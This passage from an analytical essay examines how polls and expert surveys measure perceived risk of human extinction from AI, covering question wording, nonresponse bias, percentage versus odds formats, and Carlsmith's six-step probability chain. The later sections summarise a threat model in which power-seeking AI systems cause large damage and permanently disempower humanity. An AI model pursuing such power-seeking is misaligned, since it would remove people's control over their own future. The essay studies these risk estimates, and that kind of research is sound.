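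Poll respondents seem to use "not at all likely" just as loosely. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023) report that about 66% of US adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely" in an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that offered verbal labels. When they asked a new sample for a percentage in June 2023, they estimated that only 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. The June question covered a longer period, up to 2100, which must explain some of the difference. But many people probably also use "not at all likely" for a risk of one or two per cent.

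The most common answer in June was about 1%, while the median was 15% and the mean 26%. Elsey and Moss caution that people who state a percentage may not fully grasp what it implies, and expect such answers to depend heavily on the wording and response options.

The 2026 poll provides much less information about voters' estimates. Even if all 3,008 voters took "likely" to mean a probability above 50%, their mean estimate could be anywhere from about 13.5% to 63.5%. It would be at the low end if the 27% who said "likely" were all just above 50% and everyone else was at zero, and at the high end if the 27% were certain of extinction and everyone else was at exactly 50%.

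### Naming AI without a prompt

All these polls put AI and extinction in the same question. Rethink Priorities (2024) did not mention AI and instead asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". An AI model sorted the written answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand. About 9% of respondents named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics.

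In 2023, YouGov had given British respondents a list and let them choose up to three causes. About 17% chose AI or robots, nearly twice the share in the open survey. The gap is more striking because YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two causes each, while most people in the open survey named three, which should have made every figure in the open survey higher. Climate change was higher there, at 58% compared with 38% in YouGov's poll, but AI was lower.

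Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly, until seeing AI on a pollster's list reassures them. The organisation had looked for such self-censorship in its US poll of April 2023 by asking people to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said so themselves. This might mean that people hide their own fears, or only that they overestimate other people's.

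Unprompted answers show what comes to mind rather than what people think is likely. A respondent who gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity could leave it out because three other dangers seem worse, while one who thinks extinction is practically impossible still has three boxes to fill and might put AI in one.

### Agreeing that extinction is a priority

Surveys often ask whether people agree with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, which calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement has ranged from 70% among US voters in AIPI's July 2023 poll to about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in April 2024. The Harvard figure comes from *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which had 273 usable replies.

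Three polls of Americans in 2023 differ widely, so the lower figure for Harvard students doesn't necessarily show that they are less worried than voters. Elsey and Moss estimated that 59% of US adults agreed in June, and AIPI found 70% agreement in July. In October the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, put the statement to people in nine countries, including the US. Its *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports agreement ranging from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, so the US figure was no higher than 56%. It is hard to believe that agreement really fell by 14 points or more between July and October.

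The share of respondents who took neither side varied a great deal. In the October survey, no more than 13% disagreed in any country, so at least 31% in every country took neither side. In Elsey and Moss's American poll, 26% disagreed and only about 15% took neither side. Fewer Germans in the October survey agreed with the statement than Americans in Elsey and Moss's poll (40% compared with 59%), but the ratio of agreement to disagreement was higher among the Germans, at least 3 to 1 compared with about 2.3 to 1. The centre's summary of the October survey also quotes the statement without the words "from AI". If respondents saw that version, some may have been agreeing that humanity should avoid extinction from any cause.

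The Harvard students could also choose a neutral answer. Those who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the statement. But few students raised extinction themselves. When they wrote down their biggest worries about generative AI, 9 mentioned it and 44 mentioned job loss.

Agreement with the statement doesn't show how likely a person thinks catastrophe is, and neither does support for slowing AI development, because a priority depends on the stakes as well as the likelihood. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so someone who puts the risk at 1% has good reason to agree. Someone who puts it at 30% could disagree because they think nothing can reduce the risk, or that nuclear war is more urgent.

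People who disagree give reasons of this kind. In a follow-up survey, researchers asked Americans to explain their answers to the same statement. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, and about 22% said AI was not a threat yet. Only 23% said outright that AI would not cause extinction. Some gave more than one reason.

Elsey and Moss asked respondents both kinds of question, and the answers were only loosely connected. A clear majority agreed with the statement, but the most common estimate of the risk was about 1%, and half of adults put it at 15% or less. At least 9% of adults must therefore have agreed while putting the risk at 15% or less, and the true share is probably much larger.

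Respondents can also agree that something should be "a global priority" without ranking anything else lower. AI Impacts, a research group that has compiled US polls, notes that most people agree with the statement but consider AI less important than nuclear war, climate change and pandemics when they compare the risks directly. In The Argument's 2026 poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction chose two other issues.

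## Question wording in the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

In its surveys, AI Impacts asks AI researchers for percentages, which national polls rarely do. It also randomly assigns respondents in the same survey to different versions of a question, so any difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance comes from the wording.

The latest round with published results appears to be the one from October 2023. Katja Grace, who has led every round, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had also run the survey in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". The survey that Sandle covered in November 2026 found that more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI, but it is not a substitute for a newer AI Impacts round. In 2023 AI Impacts asked what speed of progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future,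 and about 35% chose slower progress while 38% chose faster. Stopping was not among the options, so the two results don't show a trend.

### Who received which question

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round, which drew on two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 round used the same two. For 2023 the organisers added three more conferences and a journal, and emailed every author whose address they could find.

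| Survey | People invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors from the same two conferences | 738 | about 17% |
| 2023 | 18,459 authors from five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% |

Widening the pool doesn't seem to have changed the results. Where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.

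Two kinds of question in the 2023 survey dealt with extinction. In the first, all respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

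The second kind of question came near the end and asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It had three versions, and each respondent saw one at random. Half saw a general version, which gave the cause as "future AI advances". A quarter saw a loss-of-control version, which gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter saw the general version with a deadline of 100 years.

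| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" effect of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Adding the deadline did not change the median and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Perhaps researchers think nearly all the danger falls within the next century, which would fit their other forecasts. They may also have paid little attention to the deadline.

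### Two outcomes in one number

The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers two outcomes, and respondents gave one number for both. A researcher who puts extinction at 0.1% and disempowerment without extinction at 4.9% would answer 5%, and so would one who puts extinction at 5% and thinks disempowerment without extinction won't happen. The median of 5% therefore doesn't show how much of that probability respondents assigned to extinction.

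Each respondent also had to decide what counted as "similarly" severe disempowerment. Respondents might disagree, for example, about whether a future in which AI systems make every important decision but people live long, comfortable lives is at all similar to extinction.

Grace says she combined the outcomes to cover any future that amounts to the end of humanity, including those with survivors. According to AI Impacts, there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total, because several respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about dangers other than extinction. Grace warns that calling the combined result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Her own team's paper reports these results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and journalists shorten the phrase too.

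Splitting the question in two would easily fix this. It would also allow a fairer comparison with the 2022 superforecasters' estimates, which covered only extinction.

### A narrower event with a higher median

In 2022, the median probability was 10% for the loss-of-control version of the question and 5% for the general version, and the loss-of-control median was higher again in 2023. Yet the loss-of-control probability cannot be higher, because the general version covers all human extinction caused by AI advances, including extinction by an AI that humans fail to control.

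No respondent saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. In 2022, only 149 people answered the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version, and random groups that small can differ a good deal by chance.

Rounding magnifies small differences in people's answers. The eight medians AI Impacts has published for extremely bad outcomes across the three rounds are all exactly 5% or 10%. If people used the whole scale, some would have come out at 4% or 7%. Because so many people choose round numbers, the median tends to stay at 5% until about half the group answers 10% or more, and then it doubles. For example, if 51 people in a group of 101 answer 5% and 50 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If one person changes their answer from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%.

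The 2023 results came close to this tipping point. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%. The top figure must belong to the loss-of-control version, as the only one of the three with a median of 10%. That makes about 340 people out of 661, and if ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%. (Grace and colleagues describe these shares once as "greater than 10%" and once as "10% or higher", but only the second is consistent with a median of exactly 10%.)

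The means are less sensitive to rounding, and they suggest that chance is not the whole explanation. In 2022 they were 15.7% for the general version and 20.5% for the loss-of-control version, a gap of 4.8 points. That gap is unremarkable, because answers varied so widely that two groups of that size would typically differ by about 2.7 points even if the wording had no effect. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 points, but the groups were much larger and would typically differ by only about 1.2 points. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys.

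The wording probably raised the estimates. Naming a particular route to disaster can make the disaster easier to imagine, which is one way people come to judge a specific outcome more likely than the broader one that includes it. A hurried reader might also have missed the rest of the sentence and answered only how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

In the overall-impact question, the mean probability for the "extremely bad" category was 9.0%, not much more than half the 16.2% for the general version. This result is stranger because the category should include extinction and any similarly severe disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should raise the risk if anything. This time the same people answered both questions, so individuals may well have contradicted themselves.

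The difference lies mostly among the high answers. On the overall-impact question, one respondent in ten gave at least 25% to the extremely bad category, while on the general version at least a quarter gave 19% or more. The overall-impact question asks people to divide 100% among five outcomes, so they can see how little a high answer leaves for the good ones, and this may have held them back. Some might also think that humans could permanently lose control of the future without the result being extremely bad, which would make their answers consistent.

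Whether researchers appear to have become less worried between 2022 and 2023 depends on the question. The mean probability for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for the general version rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Wording had much larger effects on the researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform people. For example, in 2023 the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was about 2040 (17 years away) when the organisers gave probabilities and asked for years, but about 2057 (34 years away) when they gave years and asked for probabilities.

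Someone who thinks the chance will reach 50% in 17 years should give slightly more than 50% for the next 20 years. Respondents asked for the chance within 20 years must, on the whole, have given a lower figure. Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally to get their published date of 2047.

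The other effect is bigger. AI Impacts asked most respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the rest when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The table gives the year in which each combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

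| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two questions differed in other ways, any of which might have contributed to the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents answered the question about occupations after forecasting the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of a job that seems very hard to automate might well lead a person to choose a later date for all jobs. Some respondents may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, although the instructions were to consider only what would be feasible.

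Grace and colleagues add a third, indirect estimate in the 2025 journal version of their paper. They had asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward gives a median of 19 years until the area reaches human level. One could therefore report from the same survey that AI will match people in 19, 24 or 93 years.

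These results weaken the case for treating the median of 5% as a precise measurement. Few researchers can have had a settled date in mind, since the wording moved the group's estimate by 69 years. They probably worked out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind, and probably did the same for extinction. Grace and colleagues agree that such large framing effects suggest that even a group's combined answer is not an accurate guide.

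But the timing results don't show whether 5% is too high or too low. We also can't assume the effect is the same size for risk, because a format that doubles a number of years might not double a probability. The risk answers stayed fairly steady when AI Impacts changed the wording, and every median was 5% or 10%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the three versions of the extinction question differed by only a few words and all asked for a percentage. In an experiment with members of the public, giving examples of low odds lowered estimates far more than any change AI Impacts tried.

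The way people think about timelines could affect their answers to the 100-year version of the risk question. For someone who expects machines to master every task by 2047, a deadline in 2123 leaves more than 75 years for things to go wrong. Someone thinking about occupations, who expects them to be automated by 2116, would have only seven years left. AI Impacts didn't compare the two groups' risk answers, at least in its main results. That comparison would show whether the framing of timeline questions affects estimates of catastrophe.

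### Whether the questions presuppose a threat

The 2023 results drew immediate criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* contrasted them with the view that speculative scenarios distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, objected that the questions assume AI is a threat.

Read literally, most of the questions do not assume that AI will cause a catastrophe. Respondents could answer 0% to any version of the extinction question, and the overall-impact question offered two good outcomes alongside two bad ones. 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. The loss-of-control version comes closer to assuming the danger, because it refers to "human inability to control" AI as though this were a known fact and asks only what it might cause. That version also received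 the highest estimates.

Dietterich's point is stronger as a claim about attention. Asking about extinction makes people consider it, and someone who thinks the question is meaningless can say so only by leaving it blank. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, including misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned, even as an example. The organisers also tested draft questions by having people think aloud as they answered. These steps make it less likely that respondents misread the questions or that an alarming opening influenced their answers, but they can't show what researchers would have raised unprompted.

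Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential risk was not the researchers' main concern. According to AI Impacts, only 4% of the people invited to that survey replied, so it is at least as open to doubts about who took part as the AI Impacts surveys are.

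The findings are compatible because the UCL question ranks worries, and a risk can rank low without being judged improbable. In AI Impacts' survey, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

### Whether worried researchers were likelier to reply

The other main criticism is that people worried about AI were more likely to fill in the survey. Because 85% of those invited didn't reply, even a weak effect could matter. On the overall-impact question, about 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If only half of all invited researchers held that view, the survey figure would still be about 58% if 17.3% of that half replied and 12.7% of the others did. So a gap in response rates of less than five percentage points could raise the median from below 5% to 5%.

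Gaps of that size did exist between other groups. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Such differences don't necessarily distort the results. For example, industry and academic researchers had the same median of 5%. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply, but their median was 10%, so their absence lowered the overall estimate.

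One of AI Impacts' three main replies to the charge is that its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction. This makes a large bias less likely, but some people could still guess that the survey would cover extinction. The emails named the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, which had received a lot of press coverage. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they could first look through three pages, the last of which mentioned extinction. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. She noticed no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

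Another reply is that about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Only 655 people answered the 100-year version because of random assignment, not because the rest had skipped it, as critics inferred. In the worst case Grace considers, where the people who dropped out or skipped the question were exactly the least worried ones, the median would still be 5%.

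That settles whether many people abandoned the survey partway and whether only a handful answered the extinction questions. It is much weaker evidence about the people who never opened the email. Grace argues that if the subject put people off, more of them would have quit on reaching it. This is a fair inference, but someone ten minutes into a survey that pays $50 has a reason to continue that someone glancing at an invitation lacks.

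The strongest evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. People determined to warn the world about AI would hardly describe themselves this way, so they can't have produced the headline figure. The charge would hold only if people who had barely considered the subject also chose whether to reply based on their opinion of it.

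About 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Grace does not use this result in her defence, but it also supports her case, because a sample full of alarmed researchers would not be expected to answer this way.

The mean depends more than the median on which respondents are included. About 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of such machines. If all of them had given 50% on the general version, leaving them out would lower its mean from 16.2% to about 12%. The median would move less, partly because so many answers are exactly 5%. For the same reason, the median can stay the same even when opinions shift quite a lot, so an unchanged median is only weak evidence against bias. The responses are public, and the LessWrong post *reanalyzing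 the 2023 expert survey on progress in ai* introduces Tom Adamczewski's open-source code for analysing them, so anyone can check how the whole distribution changes when a group is left out.

None of this shows what people who refused to take part think. In 2024 AI Impacts included a link in its emails where people could explain why they were declining, but only 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of the 12 said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such surveys, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve replies are too few to estimate anything from, but they confirm that some people decline because of their views.

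Varying the payment is a better way to test whether respondents' interest in the subject biased the results. In 2023 AI Impacts first offered $50 to a random 5% of its list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so it presumably included more people with no special interest in the subject. If that group had given lower estimates, that would have been direct evidence of bias. But the organisers soon offered the reward to everyone, including the unpaid group, which made the two groups harder to compare. Grace has since suggested paying some respondents much more than $50 to see whether the answers change.

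## Percentages, odds and chains of steps

In a survey of the public, the organisers of the 2022 tournament changed the extinction question far more than AI Impacts had. They asked for a "1 in X" chance instead of a percentage and showed people examples of rare events, and the median estimate of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

To compare the public's estimates with those of superforecasters and specialists, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' (1% and 0.38%) and the specialists' (6% and 3%). Ezra Karger, research director of the institute that ran the tournament, said in a podcast episode,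 *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that he had first thought the institute could have skipped the experts and asked random people on the internet.

The organisers then questioned the same people again, first showing them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

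| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

People who retell this result sometimes mistakenly compare the 5% for any cause with the 1 in 30 million for AI, which makes the drop look twice as large as it was.

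The same group of people produced estimates of 2% and 1 in 30 million. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. Governments would treat these two risks differently.

The relative sizes of the risks changed much less. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the first format and half in the second. Respondents may have had a rough idea of how AI compares with other dangers but almost no idea what probability to give either.

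### Two changes at once

The second survey used a different answer scale and different examples, so either could have caused the drop. Respondents had also answered the question before, and some may have taken being asked again, with a list that included lightning deaths, as a hint that their first answer was too high.

Readers disagreed about the cause in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One blamed the scale, arguing that people see percentages mostly in the middle of the range, as in election forecasts, and "1 in X" mostly for long shots such as winning the lottery. To this reader, 0.1% felt like a low estimate and one in a thousand felt like a high one, though they are equal. Another expected the list of very rare events to matter more and offered a small bet on it.

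An experiment could settle the bet by randomly assigning new respondents to four groups, each given one scale and one set of examples. In the table below, the top-left and bottom-right figures are the survey's two medians for AI, and the other two are invented.

| | Mostly common examples | Mostly rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage scale | 1 in 50 | 1 in 300,000 |
| "1 in X" scale | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 30 million |

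With these results, changing the scale would lower the estimate by a factor of 100 whichever examples people saw, and changing the examples would lower it by a factor of 6,000 on either scale. Together they would account for the whole 600,000-fold drop (100 × 6,000). If the bottom-right figure were lower than this predicts, the two changes would be reinforcing each other. Adding two groups who see no examples would help, because common examples might push estimates up.

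The reader who offered the bet proposed running two of the four groups. One would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would see mostly common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. Comparing these groups would show which change is stronger, but testing whether the two changes reinforce each other requires all four.

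The institute has some evidence that the examples matter. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when it removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability that was left. If lightning replaced the presidency at the bottom of the list, the estimate of someone who does this would rise 33-fold, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 300,000. Such a person seems to mean only "as unlikely as anything here". A list of answer options could have a similar effect. If a survey offers fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, respondents may conclude that sensible people give low answers.

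People can give answers below 1% on a percentage scale, though they may treat 1%, the most common answer in Elsey and Moss's survey, as the lowest option. In the institute's first survey, the public's median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%, so the percentage format alone did not force anyone to answer as high as 2% for 2100.

The "1 in X" format can also mislead. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that frequencies can be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, because percentages that small need decimals. It also warns against comparing chances with different denominators. Readers may see 1 in 700 as more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Respondents who had just read ten "1 in X" examples had to make this kind of comparison. Anyone who thought AI was more dangerous than lightning, and so typed a number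 above 300,000, recorded the opposite of what they believed.

Asking "how many chances in 10 million?" would avoid this problem, since a bigger number would then mean a bigger risk. But mentioning 10 million would suggest that the answer should be small. A survey could instead ask for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then for a more exact figure. It could also restate each answer in other forms and let people revise it. Someone who typed 2% would see that this is 1 in 50, or 6,000 times the lifetime chance of dying from lightning.

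### Which number people mean

Karger suspects that people who give a low number often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. His example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. A journalist asked her for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. As Karger recalls, she said she had to be an optimist, and then answered about 15%. If people use percentages this loosely, some of those who answered 2% may have meant that extinction was extremely unlikely but not impossible.

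That doesn't make 1 in 30 million a better measure of what they believe, because so low an estimate requires remarkable confidence. Someone who thinks there is just a 1% chance that the AI researchers' median of 5% is the right probability should give an estimate of at least 1% × 5% = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. To get as low as 1 in 30 million, they would have to give the researchers less than one chance in 1.5 million of being right. Few respondents can have been so sure, so it is more likely that neither median reflects a settled belief.

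Examples can still help people estimate quantities they know something about. During the podcast, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He then told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that fatal allergies were probably more common than fatal lightning strikes, and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000.

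Here the example raised Rodriguez's estimate to well above the example's own figure, because she could compare the two causes of death. One person's success proves little. Respondents also had no similar way to compare extinction with lightning. Karger expects examples from across the range of probabilities to improve forecasts of rare events, but he told Rodriguez that nobody yet knew whether they did on average.

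Leaving the examples out can also affect the estimates. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes asking medical experts to mark several probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The experts were uncomfortable with having so little to go by, and they seemed to space their marks to look attractive. Offering them choices between lotteries didn't work well either, because the situations were hard to imagine and the method took too long.

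Researchers can test formats on small probabilities they already know, such as the risk of dying from lightning. In 2024 the institute was running a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Results from the first few hundred people suggested that some formats produced more accurate answers than others, though Karger wasn't sure this would hold up. He hopes to move in stages from known risks to harder ones, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time. The last stage, extinction, would still depend on the untested assumption that the format that works best for lightning also works best for an event with no record.

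### Whether experts would move as far

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's own participants less than the public, because most of the specialists had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The employee added that the organisers had thought a lot about framing effects but not much about this one, and that its size had surprised them.

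Another commenter accepted all this but replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. For instance, superforecasters' estimates might fall by a factor of 1,000 and specialists' by a factor of 10,000. The tournament's median estimates for extinction from AI would then fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters, and from 3% to about 1 in 330,000 for specialists. The specialists' estimate would go from about eight times the superforecasters' to slightly below it. Even a tenfold drop in the specialists' estimate would bring it to 0.3%, less than the superforecasters' published figure.

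Superforecasters can use very small percentages. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, which supports the employee's view. But expertise in a subject doesn't protect people from framing effects. Grace and colleagues found these effects in all the forecasts AI researchers gave them in 2016, though they were much smaller than a factor of 1,000.

As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the public experiment with experts or superforecasters, and nobody appears to have published such a test since.

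### Carlsmith's six steps

Another way to avoid asking for a tiny number is to ask for several larger ones and multiply them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used this method to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power for themselves will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined this as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, whether or not it kills everyone.

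He divided the route to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability if all earlier steps happen | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
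| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying is correct even though the steps are related, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. All six numbers lie between 40% and 95%, a range people use every day.

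The product is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and six at 65% give 7.5%. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% for any of Carlsmith's steps, but raising each of his first five probabilities by ten percentage points would increase his total from 5% to 12%, and lowering them by the same amount would reduce it to 1.8%.

Carlsmith's own tests show the same thing. When he used low or high estimates for the steps, the overall probability varied from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note saying it had risen above 10%.

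Other people's totals vary far more. David Thorstad, a philosopher who reviewed the report, put the risk at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Six equally likely steps would each need a probability of less than 8% to produce that figure.

The estimates for individual steps are useful even if nobody trusts the total. Two people who both say 5% may disagree about almost every step, while the gap between 5% and 10% may come only from a disagreement about whether safe systems are much harder to build. Carlsmith offered his numbers mainly to make such disagreements easier to discuss. He warned that he hadn't defined the steps precisely enough for a prediction market, so people who disagree about a step may be interpreting it differently.

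### Why more steps can lower the answer

Critics of this method, including Yudkowsky, argue that it is biased towards low totals. One reason is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If a step is 96% likely, a forecaster who never goes above 90% will give it 90%. If an organiser splits the step into two equally likely parts, each part is about 98% likely, but the forecaster still gives each 90%, and the product is 81%. With four parts it is 66%. An organiser could therefore lower the total by adding steps, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new.

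People may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith's fifth step assumes that AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, despite earlier warnings. He thought things would look dire by then and gave the step 40%. Someone who answered from today's perspective instead might say 10%, which would cut the total from 5.1% to 1.3%.

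Carlsmith tried to check for these problems by rewriting the argument. A version with three steps gave 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%. He also wrote versions about things going well. In the shorter of these, there is a 35% chance that nobody can affordably build the systems. If they can, there is a 65% chance that safe systems are not much harder to build. If they are, there is an 80% chance that humanity avoids catastrophe anyway. The chance of a good outcome is then

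35% + 65% × 65% + 65% × 35% × 80% = 95.5%,

which again leaves about 4.5% for catastrophe.

The close match is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference. Carlsmith had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the versions, and he doubted that the exercise removed much bias, because he was used to thinking in six steps. Every scenario that fits the six steps also fits the three, so the shorter version should have given at least 5.1%, but it gave 4.6%. He would regard that difference as noise.

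Positive wording helps only with some kinds of bias. A forecaster who avoids only high numbers might understate a 95% chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but still give a 5% chance that it wouldn't be. A forecaster who avoids both ends of the scale will make the same mistake with either wording. An organiser could measure these effects by randomly assigning new respondents to the three-step, six-step or positive version and comparing their totals.

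Asking for the total directly can cause the opposite error, because someone who gives a single number for AI catastrophe may not notice how many separate things have to go wrong first. Carlsmith makes this point to defend his method, and suggests that splitting the argument into even more steps might be valuable for the same reason.

### Routes outside the chain

A chain of steps describes one route to disaster, and others may exist. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A developer might release one by accident, or a system that doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition might seek power anyway. He therefore treats the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. But if those six probabilities are too high, the true risk could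 be well below 5%.

His 5% estimate excludes other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power, and anything after 2070. It therefore covers a much narrower event than the AI researchers' median of 5% in 2023, and the two figures match only by coincidence.

An organiser who worries about missing routes to catastrophe could list them and ask for the probability of each. This tends to push the total up because, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned, people can give the parts of a set more probability than the whole. Five independent routes at 2% each combine to nearly 10%, but a respondent who thinks of 2% as "very unlikely" may not have meant to imply a total that high. The same reluctance to use extreme numbers can therefore lower the result of a chain and raise that of a list.

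Combining the two would mean building a separate chain for each route, which takes a lot of work. Borrowing an existing chain is easier, and some forecasters in the 2022 tournament borrowed Carlsmith's. Any route missing from his chain could then be missing from all their estimates.

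## Estimates by well-known people as anchors: surveys of the AI safety community

Forecasters can borrow a well-known person's overall estimate as easily as Carlsmith's chain of steps. Dozens of researchers, executives and journalists have publicly given a p(doom), and people who work on AI safety have probably heard several of these figures before anyone asks for their own. A remembered figure could act as an anchor or provide useful information.

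### A number from a wheel of fortune

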